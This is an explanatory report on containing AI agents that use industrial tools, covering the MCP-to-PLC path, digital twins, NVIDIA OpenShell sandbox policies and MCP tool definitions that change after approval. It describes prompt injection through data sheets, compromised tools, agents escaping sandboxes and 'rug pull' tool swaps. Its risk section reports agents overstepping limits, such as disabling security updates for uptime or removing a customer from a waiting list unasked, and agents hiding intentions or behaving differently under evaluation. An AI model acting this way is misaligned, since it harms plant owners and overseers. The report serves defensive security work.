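# Sandboxed runtimes and version-controlled APIs as a security boundary for AI agents that use industrial tools and digital twins

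## How agents reach engineering software, digital twins and machines

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result, and choosing the next call until it has finished a task. The tools are software functions, such as a database search or a command that sends an email. In industry, they can also be functions of a design program, a simulator, a programming kit for machine controllers, or the software that runs a plant, so a tool call can lead to a valve opening. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as those in pumping stations and on car assembly lines.

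Companies that let agents near operational technology (OT) commonly contain them in two ways. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses its code can reach. They also make the agent act through fixed, versioned interfaces instead of letting it use a computer freely. Both measures come from ordinary software work, where the worst outcome is usually lost or leaked data. How well they work for machines depends on what lies between the model and the machine.

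Most industrial agents are still at an early stage of development. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications for *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* and kept the 88 that described a concrete system. Of those, 66 were somewhere between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only 8 were at or near deployment. The review recorded helping a human user as a purpose 71 times and controlling a process 23 times. The search was run in September 2025, so these counts miss more than a year of work, and companies don't publish everything they install. Still, the typical agent in this literature advises a person, and a minority act on equipment. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Xia and colleagues that does act on equipment. Its agents plan the work of a modular production line, call low-level control interfaces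 and exchange data with digital twins.

### From a typed request to a valve

Suppose a process engineer asks an agent to bring mixing tank 3 down from 62 to 60 degrees.

A language model only produces text. For this request, it produces a short structured message that names a tool (set the temperature) and its arguments (tank 3, 60.0). Other software must turn that message into an action through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of functions that one program offers to others.

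Many developers now expose the API through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for making software functions available to AI agents as tools. The US National Security Agency's security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), traces MCP's popularity to Anthropic's open-source release in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software development kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

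In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the user works in, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server offers a program's tools. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each entry to have a unique name, a plain-language description, and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The model picks a tool from the list, the client sends the call, the server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model.

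Those rules also require servers to validate inputs and apply access controls, and they recommend that a human always be able to deny a call. But the protocol itself cannot enforce any of this. The NSA found that many implementations leave out authentication, and that those with it often don't separate read permission from write permission. That separation matters a lot in a plant, where an agent that can set the temperature of a tank, not just read it, is in effect an operator.

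Better programming can't make validation catch every mistake. The schema can reject the word "sixty" where a number belongs, and the server can reject 600 as out of range, but if the model writes tank 2 where the engineer meant tank 3, the call still passes both checks.

The server then hands the request to an engineering program. Some requests stop there, at least until a person decides what to do with the result, such as a changed drawing from a design program or a forecast from a simulator. A request for a live temperature goes on to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software through which operators watch and command a plant. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how a control server in such a system polls the equipment at set intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, displays the values to operators, and sends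 out new set points (target values).

In many plants, SCADA software and the controllers below it communicate through OPC UA, an industrial standard that exposes a machine's data and callable functions in a typed structure. Tank 3 might appear as an object with a measured temperature, a set point and a function that starts the stirrer. The OPC Foundation (2025), which maintains the standard, dates its first client-server form to 2006 and places it between controller and SCADA. Later extensions added connections to business systems, the cloud and field devices. The standard's own security functions include authentication, authorization and secure channels, according to the SIST (2026) catalogue entry for its overview part.

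*Presidential Welcome March 2026* (OPC Foundation, 2026) argues that OPC UA is "not a protocol" but a standard way to model machines and their relationships. The distinction matters when an agent reads the data, because a language model can interpret a labelled tank temperature in degrees much more easily than a bare 62. In April, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert all of its more than 430 companion specifications, the models for particular industries and machine types, into formats that suit AI systems, including MCP. If the work succeeds, connecting an agent to a machine will take much less custom programming than it does now, which makes the question of what the agent is permitted to do more pressing.

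The last computer on the path is the PLC, or programmable logic controller, which reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. In the control loop NIST describes, a sensor measures a physical property, the controller compares the measurement with the set point and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor carries it out. Here the PLC receives a set point of 60.0, compares it with the measured 62, and closes the steam valve a little.

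So the agent never operates the valve directly. It changes the temperature setpoint, and the PLC's control loop keeps working towards that value until the setpoint changes, even if the value is wrong.

An agent can also reach the machine through the programming software on an engineering workstation, which can change the PLC's program and so the rules by which the valve moves. NIST lists unauthorized changes to instructions, commands and alarm thresholds among the incidents that can damage equipment or endanger life. It advises plants to keep a PLC's key switch in the "Run" position, which blocks program changes on many controllers, except while someone is programming it. Hazardous processes often also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Plants traditionally kept this system physically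 apart from the ordinary controls, but some modern designs connect the two. The owner of a plant with a connected design can't assume that an agent on the control network has no path to the safety system.

### Models, shadows and twins

Few engineers want to test an agent on a running plant, and many would rather give it a digital copy. People call nearly all such copies digital twins, even though they differ in how closely they are integrated with the real object. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) uses this difference to sort the literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, based on which way data flows automatically between the object and its copy.

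| Kind of copy | Data from plant to copy | Data from copy to plant | What an agent's write changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | The copy |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | The copy, often only until the next update from the plant |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | The copy and, through it, the plant |

If the copy of tank 3 is a digital model, an engineer entered its values by hand, and the agent can set the temperature to 60 or 600 without heating the real tank. If it is a digital shadow, live readings flow in from the plant but nothing flows back, so the agent's write still doesn't affect the real tank. In a synchronised twin, the same write can reach the PLC and move the steam valve.

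Errors in a digital model or digital shadow can still cause harm indirectly, when people act on them. Someone may build something from a model's bad result. A shadow's errors can cause harm sooner, because operators may be watching it to decide what to do next. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators as a possible OT incident, since it can lead them to take the wrong action.

A digital twin can control the plant even if it has the same diagrams and tool names as an offline model, so it is not in itself a sandbox. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on true twins in 2018 and more on models and shadows, so the label alone was a poor guide to what a system could do. The data flow also needs rechecking over time, because somebody can later add an automatic link back to the plant without touching the agent or its tools. From then on, a write that used to be an experiment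 is a command to the plant. To experiment without that risk, engineers have to cut the return link or work on a separate copy, as they do when they simulate an action before the plant carries it out.

### What a sandbox checks and what a version identifies

The sandbox sits at the start of the path, around the agent and any code it writes. One example is NVIDIA's OpenShell, an isolated runtime for engineering agents. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each request against a policy before letting it through. This works well against an agent that tries to open the payroll folder, install a program or contact an unknown address.

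An agent that adjusts temperatures needs to reach the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, so the policy has to allow that connection. The supervisor's control over the agent's requests then depends on how much of each message it can read. The July 2026 version of MCP moved the method and tool name into the headers, the short labels at the front of a web message, where a gateway can check them without opening the rest. MCP also lets server developers copy selected arguments into headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true/false values. A header check could therefore allow changes to tank 3 and refuse changes to tank 2. But a target of 60.5 degrees, declared as a decimal number, stays in the body of the message, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot check it.

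Version control gives each state of a file or program an identifier and keeps the history, so that people can see what changed and restore an earlier state. Version pinning is stricter because the system accepts a tool, interface or file only if it matches the exact version that someone approved. A version can belong to the interface an agent uses, to the tool behind it, or to the engineering object that the tool changes, so an agent with a versioned interface may still be using an unversioned tool or changing an unversioned object.

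Every MCP request now carries the protocol version, which is 2026-07-28 for the current release. A company can version the names and schemas of its own tools in the same way. The protocol version determines how both sides read the message, but a server may change its list of tools under the same version.

A tool's owner can rewrite its code while its name, description and schema stay the same. The NSA warns that such a change in an already approved server may go unnoticed and trigger no new review. Pinning the interface doesn't prevent this, so the company would have to pin the server's software too, which is harder if a supplier runs the server.

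The engineering object is the drawing, the controller program or the set of machine parameters. Engineers call its officially released version the baseline, and later work depends on it. Even when the approved interface and tool both work properly, an agent can produce a wrong result by using them to edit last year's revision of a PLC program. The physical process has no versions, so an engineer can restore yesterday's set point from the history but can't restore a batch that has already overheated.

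The long life of industrial equipment also complicates pinning. NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for ordinary IT, and software updates often have to wait for testing and a planned outage. The MCP project promises to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months. A plant that pins its agent's interface will probably have to choose several times during one machine's life between keeping an unsupported version and getting a new one approved.

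### Four sources of harm

Security specialists usually describe damage by the property it harms. Confidentiality means only the right people can read something. Integrity means data and programs are correct and nobody has altered them without permission. Availability means the system works when people need it. For operational technology (OT), they add physical safety.

The most common source of harm is an unintentional mistake by the agent, such as misreading a vague request, mixing up two units of measurement or picking the wrong tank. Henkel and colleagues counted 308 mentions of limitations across their 88 publications. Hallucination and instability, which covers wrong numbers and different answers on repeated runs, accounted for 33 mentions, and misused tools or plans that would not execute accounted for 17. A plan that won't execute is less dangerous because somebody sees an error. A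 wrong command that does execute damages the integrity of the plant's settings and may then harm safety and availability. Mistakes compromise confidentiality less often, though an agent can put a secret drawing in the wrong folder.

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. An engineer's request and the contents of a maintenance log both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to tell them apart. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six security agencies from five countries, gives web searches and phishing emails as possible sources of such text. In a factory, it could also be in a supplier's data sheet or a work order. The attacker writes the instruction, so they can choose whether to try to leak a recipe, change a set point or stop a line, and they need no account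 at the plant. The agent's permissions limit the damage, which is the argument for least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs.

A compromised tool can cause harm even when the model works as intended. The Australian Signals Directorate guide gives the example of an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A compromised industrial tool can also return false readings. If it reports 50 degrees when tank 3 is at 62, an agent with the right goal and sound reasoning will turn up the heat. This undermines the integrity of the measurements and can endanger safety. Confidentiality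 is also at risk, since the tool receives whatever the agent sends it.

The remaining source is an agent that pursues a goal its user did not set. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates because they require reboots. They also note that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a milder, real case in which a gym-booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what the user wanted. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate treats the case as goal misalignment, but it is close to an honest mistake because the agent was still working for its user.

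In a plant, a goal like uptime conflicts directly with safety, because alarms and automatic shutdowns reduce production time. An agent that loosened them would damage integrity and safety, but availability would look excellent until an accident. Passing a test is also weaker evidence against this source of harm than against mistakes. An agent that confuses tanks will probably do so in a trial too, but the six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

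### Why OT puts safety and availability first

Office security programs typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, although elsewhere in the same guide it puts integrity before availability. Both rankings put safety first and confidentiality last because OT software acts directly on the physical world. An outsider who learns a tank's temperature gains little, but a wrong temperature can ruin a batch or injure someone. Many processes also run continuously, with outages planned days or weeks ahead, so even a reboot may be unacceptable.

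This ranking changes what makes a good containment measure. In an office, the supervisor can block a doubtful call or shut the agent down, and the worst result is usually a delay. Stopping can be dangerous in a plant, for example if an agent has opened a tank's inlet and the supervisor blocks the call that would close it. NIST says that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", and that access controls should not hinder operators in an emergency. Whoever writes the policy for an agent in OT therefore has to decide which calls to refuse and what state the plant should be in after a refusal.

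## NVIDIA OpenShell: an isolated runtime for engineering agents

OpenShell is an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, an environment in which other programs run. According to NVIDIA, existing agents can run in it without code changes, so a company that already has an agent for simulations can add the sandbox later.

NVIDIA also offers OpenShell as part of NemoClaw, a blueprint for agents that work on one task for a long time. NemoClaw combines OpenShell with a language model and a harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a work loop. In this combination, OpenShell is the security boundary. According to NVIDIA's security guide for NemoClaw, NemoClaw configures the main controls and OpenShell enforces them.

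OpenShell is new and changes quickly. In June, NVIDIA (2026) still called it an early preview. Blanco (2026), in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA*, dates version 0.1.0 to 28 September, and Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7 on 3 November. Version 0.1.6, a week earlier, stopped the gateway (which manages the sandboxes) from starting without some form of authentication. An owner who tested one version should recheck the defaults after every upgrade.

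### Who builds on it

At a trade show in Taipei in June 2026, NVIDIA named about a dozen engineering software companies that were building agents with NemoClaw or OpenShell. The announcements mix working products with demonstrations and plans, and often readers can tell them apart only by the verb used.

| Company | Task for the agent | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Verifying chip designs with its ChipStack agent | In use, with NVIDIA as first customer |
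| nTop | Running repeated changes to a design's geometry | In use, according to NVIDIA |
| Synopsys | Simulating and improving the cooling of graphics processors | Demonstrated at the show |
| Neural Concept | Chaining simulations to design electric motors | Demonstrated, with deployment under way |
| Dassault Systèmes | Design, simulation and manufacturing operations | Being turned into a product |
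| Siemens | Planning work across several tools for chip and circuit-board design | Integration under way |
| PhysicsX and Microsoft | Simulating heat in Surface laptops | In development |
| Synera | Designing for injection moulding | In development |
| Foxconn | Turning factory sensor and machine data into action plans | In development |

NVIDIA writes that Archie, an agent from the startup P-1 AI, "already works with data center cooling and critical power systems", but this doesn't establish that Archie ran inside OpenShell during that work.

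The best-documented case of real use is Cadence's ChipStack, and the customer in this case, NVIDIA, also makes the runtime. NVIDIA reports that ChipStack cuts one verification step from weeks to hours. That would be a large gain in speed, but it is not evidence of how well the sandbox contains the agent.

Nearly all of these agents produce a design, a simulation result or a report, so a mistake affects the physical world only when somebody builds from it. Foxconn's agent is closer to the machines because it reads their data, though NVIDIA describes its output as insights and plans, which people or other software would still have to act on. On 1 December, NVIDIA listed Rockwell Automation, a large maker of PLCs, among OpenShell's adopters, so the runtime may soon be used closer to operational technology (OT) than it was in June.

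### How OpenShell starts and contains an agent

An administrator gives the gateway a policy, which lists what one agent may do, and the credentials (passwords and access keys) for the services the agent will need. The gateway stores both and creates a sandbox using ordinary container or virtual machine software, such as Docker or Kubernetes. The policy is a text file, so a company can keep it under version control and review every change, as NVIDIA recommends for audits.

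Each sandbox has its own supervisor. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox workload and launched the agent as a restricted process. By October, NVIDIA (2026) was describing a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox. The newer design is probably safer, because an agent that broke the limits on its own process would no longer share a workload with the supervisor that checks it.

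NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes what happens before the agent starts. The runtime verifies that it has no administrator rights and that the operating system can enforce the restrictions, and the supervisor confirms the boundary. The runtime then applies the file limits and blocks a set of risky requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as attempts to read another program's memory. The limits also cover any code the agent writes and any program it launches.

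**Files.** The policy has one list of paths the agent can read and another of paths it can also change. The kernel blocks access to everything else. By default, system folders are read-only, while the working folder and a temporary folder are writable. To loosen these limits, an administrator has to destroy the running sandbox and create a new one.

If the kernel cannot apply part of the company's file policy, OpenShell's default setting may let the sandbox start without some of the company's extra restrictions and record a high-severity warning. A mandatory baseline still protects OpenShell's own private files. A stricter setting prevents the sandbox from starting in that case, which seems the better choice for a company that keeps several customers' confidential designs on one machine.

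The sandbox has no direct route to the network. Under Docker, for example, OpenShell turns off the container's networking and leaves a private channel to the supervisor. The supervisor checks each connection's destination, port and calling program against the policy's list, and blocks the connection if no entry matches all three.

A permission can also extend to programs that the listed program launches. Listing the agent's main program may therefore authorize every script the agent runs, so it is safer to list only the small program that needs the service. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each authorized program when it first sees it, and blocks the connection if the file later changes. This resembles version pinning, except that OpenShell pins the first version it sees, even if nobody has approved it.

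An administrator can name an exact internal host in a policy, but a wildcard entry does not cover private addresses unless the administrator lists them separately. This is useful in a factory, where one careless wildcard could otherwise cover both a file server and a controller.

**Credentials.** The agent receives a placeholder instead of the real password. When it sends a request containing the placeholder, the supervisor checks that the policy allows the connection and that the credential belongs to that service. It then substitutes the real value outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA describes on OpenShell's product page. Because the agent never holds the password, an instruction hidden in a supplier's data sheet can't make the agent reveal it. The instruction may still make the agent use the password, because the supervisor replaces the placeholder in any request that passes both checks.

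### How closely the supervisor reads a request

By default, an allowed program can send any type of request to any part of an allowed web service. The administrator can narrow this access by setting the policy so that the supervisor inspects each request's method and path. The method is the type of action, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting data, and the path identifies the part of the service that receives the request.

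According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the "read-only" preset permits GET and two other harmless HTTP methods, and "read-write" adds the methods that create or change data. The supervisor can make a similar distinction for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but such a rule works only if each tool still does what it did when someone approved it.

By default, these finer rules only log violations. The supervisor blocks unlisted addresses from the start, but it lets an agent's forbidden write to a listed service through until the administrator switches that service to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting with logging so that companies can find faulty rules before they interrupt work. This is sensible for a trial, but it's easy to forget to switch to "enforce" afterwards. In the schema's example policy, only one of the two services has the "enforce" line, so under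 the default in the security guide, the other service's read-only rule would not stop a write.

OpenShell's policy prover checks for permissions that are too broad. It uses formal logic to determine whether a policy stays within the maximum permissions set by the organization, and if it doesn't, identifies a specific action that exceeds them. This is stronger than testing a few requests because the proof covers everything the policy grants, as the tool models it. However, if the maximum permissions include releasing designs, a policy that lets the agent release a bad design will pass.

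### A policy for a simulation agent

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to make a pump housing lighter. The agent needs access to a project folder, a licence server that confirms the company has paid for the simulation software, a solver that calculates stresses on a separate computer, and a product-data service that stores drawings and records which revision is official. An example policy could grant the following access:

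| Resource | Permission | What OpenShell checks |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read and change files for the pump housing | File path |
| Licence server | Connect from the simulation program | Host, port and program |
| Solver | Submit jobs and read results | Host, port, program, method and path |
| Product-data service | Read this part, save revisions and release one | Host, port, program, method and path |

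The licence server gets the shallowest check because many such servers don't use web requests, and OpenShell relays other traffic without inspecting it. In NVIDIA's policy format, the entry for the product-data service would look roughly like this, with invented names:

```yaml
product_data:
  endpoints:
    - host: parts.example.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
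      rules:
        - allow:
            method: GET
            path: /parts/pump-housing/**
        - allow:
            method: POST
            path: /parts/pump-housing/revisions
        - allow:
            method: POST
            path: /parts/pump-housing/release
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/local/bin/parts-client
```

The two asterisks stand for anything below that path. Now suppose the agent makes five requests during its work.

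The agent looks for a material model in the folder of another project, a compressor. That folder is on neither of the policy's path lists, so the kernel blocks access. But the product-data service probably holds the compressor's files too, and a rule that allowed reading everything under "/parts" would let the agent fetch them through the service. The example policy avoids this by naming the pump housing in the path.

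**Uploading to an unknown address.** An old project note recommends a free website for repairing simulation meshes, and the agent tries to upload the simulation model there. The site isn't on the list of allowed addresses, so the supervisor blocks the upload, whether a colleague or an attacker wrote the note. OpenShell then shows the blocked request to an operator, who can approve it. Approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so an operator who approves too quickly lets the agent keep sending company files to the site.

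If the agent searches for the password to the product-data service, it finds only a placeholder in its own settings, and it can't read the administrator's password file because that file is outside the permitted folders. However, the agent can read any file in the project folder, including an old script that a colleague left there with a password in it.

When an agent submits a solver job, the supervisor lets the request through if it comes from a permitted program and uses a permitted request type and path. The supervisor doesn't check whether the job uses the right pressure or will occupy every processor for a week while other engineers wait. The calculation also runs on the solver's computer, where the sandbox's limits on files and network addresses don't apply. The solver therefore needs its own limits on job size and access.

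**Releasing a wrong design.** The agent has thinned the pump's housing wall from 8 to 5 millimetres after simulating it at 6 bar, although the pump runs at 16 bar. The simulation finished without an error, and the agent asks the product-data service to release the new revision. The policy allows this request too, so the supervisor inserts the real credential and forwards it. The wrong design then becomes the baseline for purchasing and production.

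In the last two cases, OpenShell works as designed. The agent misuses a permitted service, perhaps without bad intent, and the rules lack the information needed to distinguish the bad request from a good one.

### What it would take to stop the release

The simplest fix is to delete the third rule. The agent can then save a revision, but a person has to release it. This follows the principle of least privilege, since the agent doesn't need permission to release a housing in order to make it lighter. Waiting for a person slows the work somewhat, but the delay is probably minor compared with the cost of casting a batch of faulty housings.

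The fix works only because the invented service has a separate path for releases. If saving and releasing used the same path and differed only in a field in the request body, set to "draft" or "released", OpenShell's ordinary web rules would treat the two requests alike, because those rules match the method, the path and any query parameters.

For services built on GraphQL, a query language in which the request body names the operation, the supervisor can also inspect that body. It could allow an operation called "saveRevision" and refuse one called "releasePart". The documented rules match an operation's type, name and top-level fields but have no setting for values, so they could not distinguish 6 bar from 16 bar.

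A company can also limit the account behind the placeholder. If the agent has its own account in the product-data service, and that account can't release parts, the service will refuse a release request even if the OpenShell policy is too permissive, for example because an engineer loosened it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists access controls alongside sandboxing, network limits and secrets management.

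If the company does want automatic releases, something has to inspect the content of the call. It could check that the revision is the one the agent was asked to change, that the simulated pressure matches the requirement, and that the required approval is present. This check might fit in the "supervisor middleware" that NVIDIA lists among OpenShell's extension points. But the company would still have to supply the engineering rules, and checking that the design is correct is harder than checking that the form is complete.

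### Why enforce the policy below the model

NVIDIA bases its case for OpenShell on the claim that "an agent cannot govern itself". A developer can tell a model never to upload company files, or build a warning into the harness, but the agent may misread the instruction or follow a malicious one instead. If it can run commands and rewrite its own tools, it may be able to change the protection. NVIDIA argues that the guardrails in coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are valuable but are inside the agent, while OpenShell puts the final control outside it.

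NVIDIA compares this with browser tabs. A browser isolates each website and checks its permissions itself, so users don't have to trust the site's code. Similarly, a supervisor that blocks every unlisted address will still block it when misleading text persuades the agent to request it, because the model's output can't change the rule.

This argument is strong for requests that a fixed rule can describe. Whether a file path is on the list doesn't depend on how the model behaves or how cleverly it is prompted. Checking requests this way also gives an investigator a clearer record than the agent's own account of what it did.

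NVIDIA overstates OpenShell's protection when it writes that even a compromised agent cannot leak private data. In its security guide, the company warns that every allowed address is a potential route for leaking data, and that an agent can send workspace content to any host it can reach. A compromised pump agent could copy confidential dimensions from the project folder into a comment field in the product-data service, where people outside the project might read them. It is better supported to say that OpenShell greatly reduces the number of places the data can go.

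Controls inside the model also have some value. The model can read the pump's specification and may detect that 6 bar is the wrong pressure, which a rule about paths cannot do. But the model may also miss the error, which is a reason to use both kinds of control and still check the design.

Enforcement outside the agent still relies on human judgement. When an agent is refused access, it can propose a change to its policy and leave the final approval to a human. This is useful when the policy omits a legitimate service, but an agent under an attacker's influence can also request the access the attacker wants. OpenShell limits the damage by requiring a separate edit before a proposed rule can open a private address, so one hasty approval shouldn't expose an internal controller.

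### What other suppliers offer

Many of OpenShell's apparent competitors use it. SAP is embedding it in the runtime of Joule Studio, its agent-building product, and ServiceNow has used it to secure a desktop agent. Canonical planned in June to package it for Ubuntu. These companies don't have to build their own sandboxes, but a serious flaw in OpenShell could affect many products at once.

In NVIDIA's June announcement, NVIDIA and Microsoft described new Windows functions for giving agents an identity, containing them and applying policies. OpenShell builds on these functions and adds more policy controls. For an engineering firm whose design software runs on Windows workstations, containment in the operating system could be easier to adopt than moving the work to Linux containers.

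Security suppliers cover other parts of the problem. VentureBeat mapped five of them and found that none covered every layer. It suggested CrowdStrike for agents' decisions and identity, Palo Alto Networks for cloud runtimes, JFrog for checking where software came from, Cisco for inspecting prompts, and WWT for tests before deployment. A manufacturer that bought all five could still lack a check on engineering details such as the thickness of the pump housing.

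Some suppliers also use hardware to protect agents. Red Hat is integrating OpenShell into its AI platform and, with NVIDIA, offers confidential containers as a technology preview. These containers use processor features that protect a program's memory from other software on the same computer, including the host system. Red Hat says the design should protect an agent at runtime even if an attacker has breached another agent.

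NVIDIA's own addition, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor on the network hardware. The company says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a policy violation. That is fast enough to interrupt many data leaks, but the pump release violates no policy, so Sentry would have nothing to detect. Suddenly quarantining an agent partway through changing a live process could also leave the plant in an unsafe state.

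One argument for hardware-backed isolation is that agents have escaped software sandboxes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* blog index lists an October 2026 post about recent incidents in which agents circumvented security controls. But even hardware-backed isolation does not guarantee protection against the misuse of permitted services. If the policy lets the pump agent release a part, a confidential container protects the agent's memory but does not stop it from releasing the wrong part.

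## MCP tool definitions that change after approval

A rule that lets an agent call a tool named "set_pressure" protects a machine only while the tool still does what it did when someone approved it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't guarantee this, because the server's owner can change the tool's definition or the code behind it at any time.

An invented server for a small test vessel might announce its tool like this:

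```json
{
  "name": "set_pressure",
  "description": "Set the target pressure in kilopascals.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "value": { "type": "number", "maximum": 600 }
    },
    "required": ["value"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The host application gives this text to the model along with the user's request. The text is usually the model's only information about the tool, so the word "kilopascals" determines which number it sends. If an engineer asks for 2.5 bar, the model converts that to 250 and calls the tool.

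Then the supplier releases an update in which the server reads the same number as bar. A value of 250 now means 25,000 kPa, a hundred times the intended pressure. The schema's maximum of 600 doesn't block the call, because 250 is still below it. A relief valve or a limit in the controller may still protect the vessel.

Real factory tools also state units in plain text. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025) describes a test in which a language model was given a drilling station and a mobile robot as MCP tools, with the units and purposes of the arguments written as code comments. The model completed all four test scenarios, including one where the user requested an unsupported drill size. Describing tools in comments saves engineers from building a formal model of every machine. However, the program will still run if the comment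 gives the unit as kilopascals but the code uses bar.

### Why a change can go unnoticed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's tool list to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when the list changes, but since MCP's July release only clients that subscribe receive them. The release also requires each tool list to carry a cache lifetime, which is five minutes in the documentation's example. MCP's *TTL for list results* describes this lifetime as "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", so a server may change the list before it expires. An agent can then work from an outdated tool description for several minutes.

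The call contains the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the protocol and client. It doesn't identify the definition the model read, so the server can't detect that the model gave the value in kilopascals.

The protocol's tool entries also have no field for a version, hash or signature, and Model Context Protocol's draft of the next revision doesn't add one. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but clients must treat these labels as untrusted hints by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that has started writing to a machine could still carry its old "read-only" label.

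*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight clients, development kits and scanners, and determined how six of them respond when an approved tool starts accepting more kinds of input. None of the six asked for a new approval. VS Code, for example, ties approvals to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. Vercel's development kit can flag any changed definition, but only if the developer turns that check on. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, describes no such check.

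Security researchers call a harmful change to a tool after approval a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, includes cases where an attacker swaps the tool's description after an audit, redirects the server's address, or adds a backdoor while keeping the same interface. The kilopascal update also changes a tool after approval, though it needs no attacker.

Changes are common in the public MCP registry, a directory where anyone can list a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. For 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same. That figure includes harmless edits, such as a corrected typo in a description. The 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks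 most of these were routine migrations, but a client can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not count changes like the one from kilopascals to bar. Most of the servers are obscure, with a median of one star on GitHub, and industrial suppliers may be more careful. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, though it would miss disguised ones. For a plant, an honest but badly announced update is probably more likely than a malicious one.

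### Version numbers and hashes

A version number shows that a tool has changed if the supplier raises it with every change. MCP has no separate field for a tool's version, but the supplier can put it in the tool's name, as in the documentation's example "DATA_EXPORT_v2". A careful supplier would publish "set_pressure_bar" as a new tool and leave the old one unchanged. Rules that allow the old tool wouldn't cover the new one, and existing calls would keep their meaning.

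Another easy precaution is to put the unit in the argument's name. If "pressure_kpa" became "pressure_bar", every old call would fail, provided the schema requires the new name and rejects unknown ones. A failed call is inconvenient but much safer than a pressure of 25,000 kPa.

Both methods depend on the supplier knowing that the meaning has changed. A programmer who swaps the unit by accident won't raise the version number or rename anything.

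Pinning a tool to an exact version may not keep its behaviour from changing. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from their recorded ones even though the pinned versions hadn't changed, three of them after a reinstall. One plausible cause is that pinning a package's version doesn't always pin the other software it depends on or an online service it calls. To pin the whole implementation, a company has to pin those parts too.

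A cryptographic hash can reveal a changed tool definition even if the supplier hides the change or forgets to report it. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing a single character produces a different one. The client or gateway stores the hash of the approved definition and compares it with the hash of the definition in each new tool list. If they differ, it blocks the tool until someone approves the new definition.

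A hash detects changes only in the text it covers. Older versions of the scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, and Ameur and colleagues confirmed that it gave no warning when only the schema changed. A hash of the input schema alone would miss changes to the description. In the pressure example, the word "kilopascals" is in the description, so an update could replace it with "bar" without changing the schema's hash.

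A hash of the whole definition detects both changes. It can't detect a change made only to the server's code, because the client never receives that code. If the server switches from kilopascals to bar but the description still specifies kilopascals, the hash will still match.

MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes SEP-1766, a proposed change to the protocol that would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. The proposal was still open in May, but a company doesn't have to wait for it because a client can calculate the hash from the definition it already receives.

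### Signatures and approved servers

A digital signature lets the client check that a definition came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody altered it afterwards. This protects against impostor servers and against tampering with the tool list on its way to the client. An attacker who has stolen the supplier's key can still sign a false definition.

The supplier can also sign a mistake. If an ordinary release changed a unit from kilopascals to bar, its signature would still be valid. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in signed software, where a signature proves who published the exact code but not what the code does.

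*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) combines signatures with versions that the supplier can't alter after release, and the client asks for approval again at each new version. It also adds a policy check before each call, which can block an approved tool if the circumstances make the call inappropriate. This check slows down each call, and an attacker can defeat it by bypassing the policy engine or falsifying the information the engine uses.

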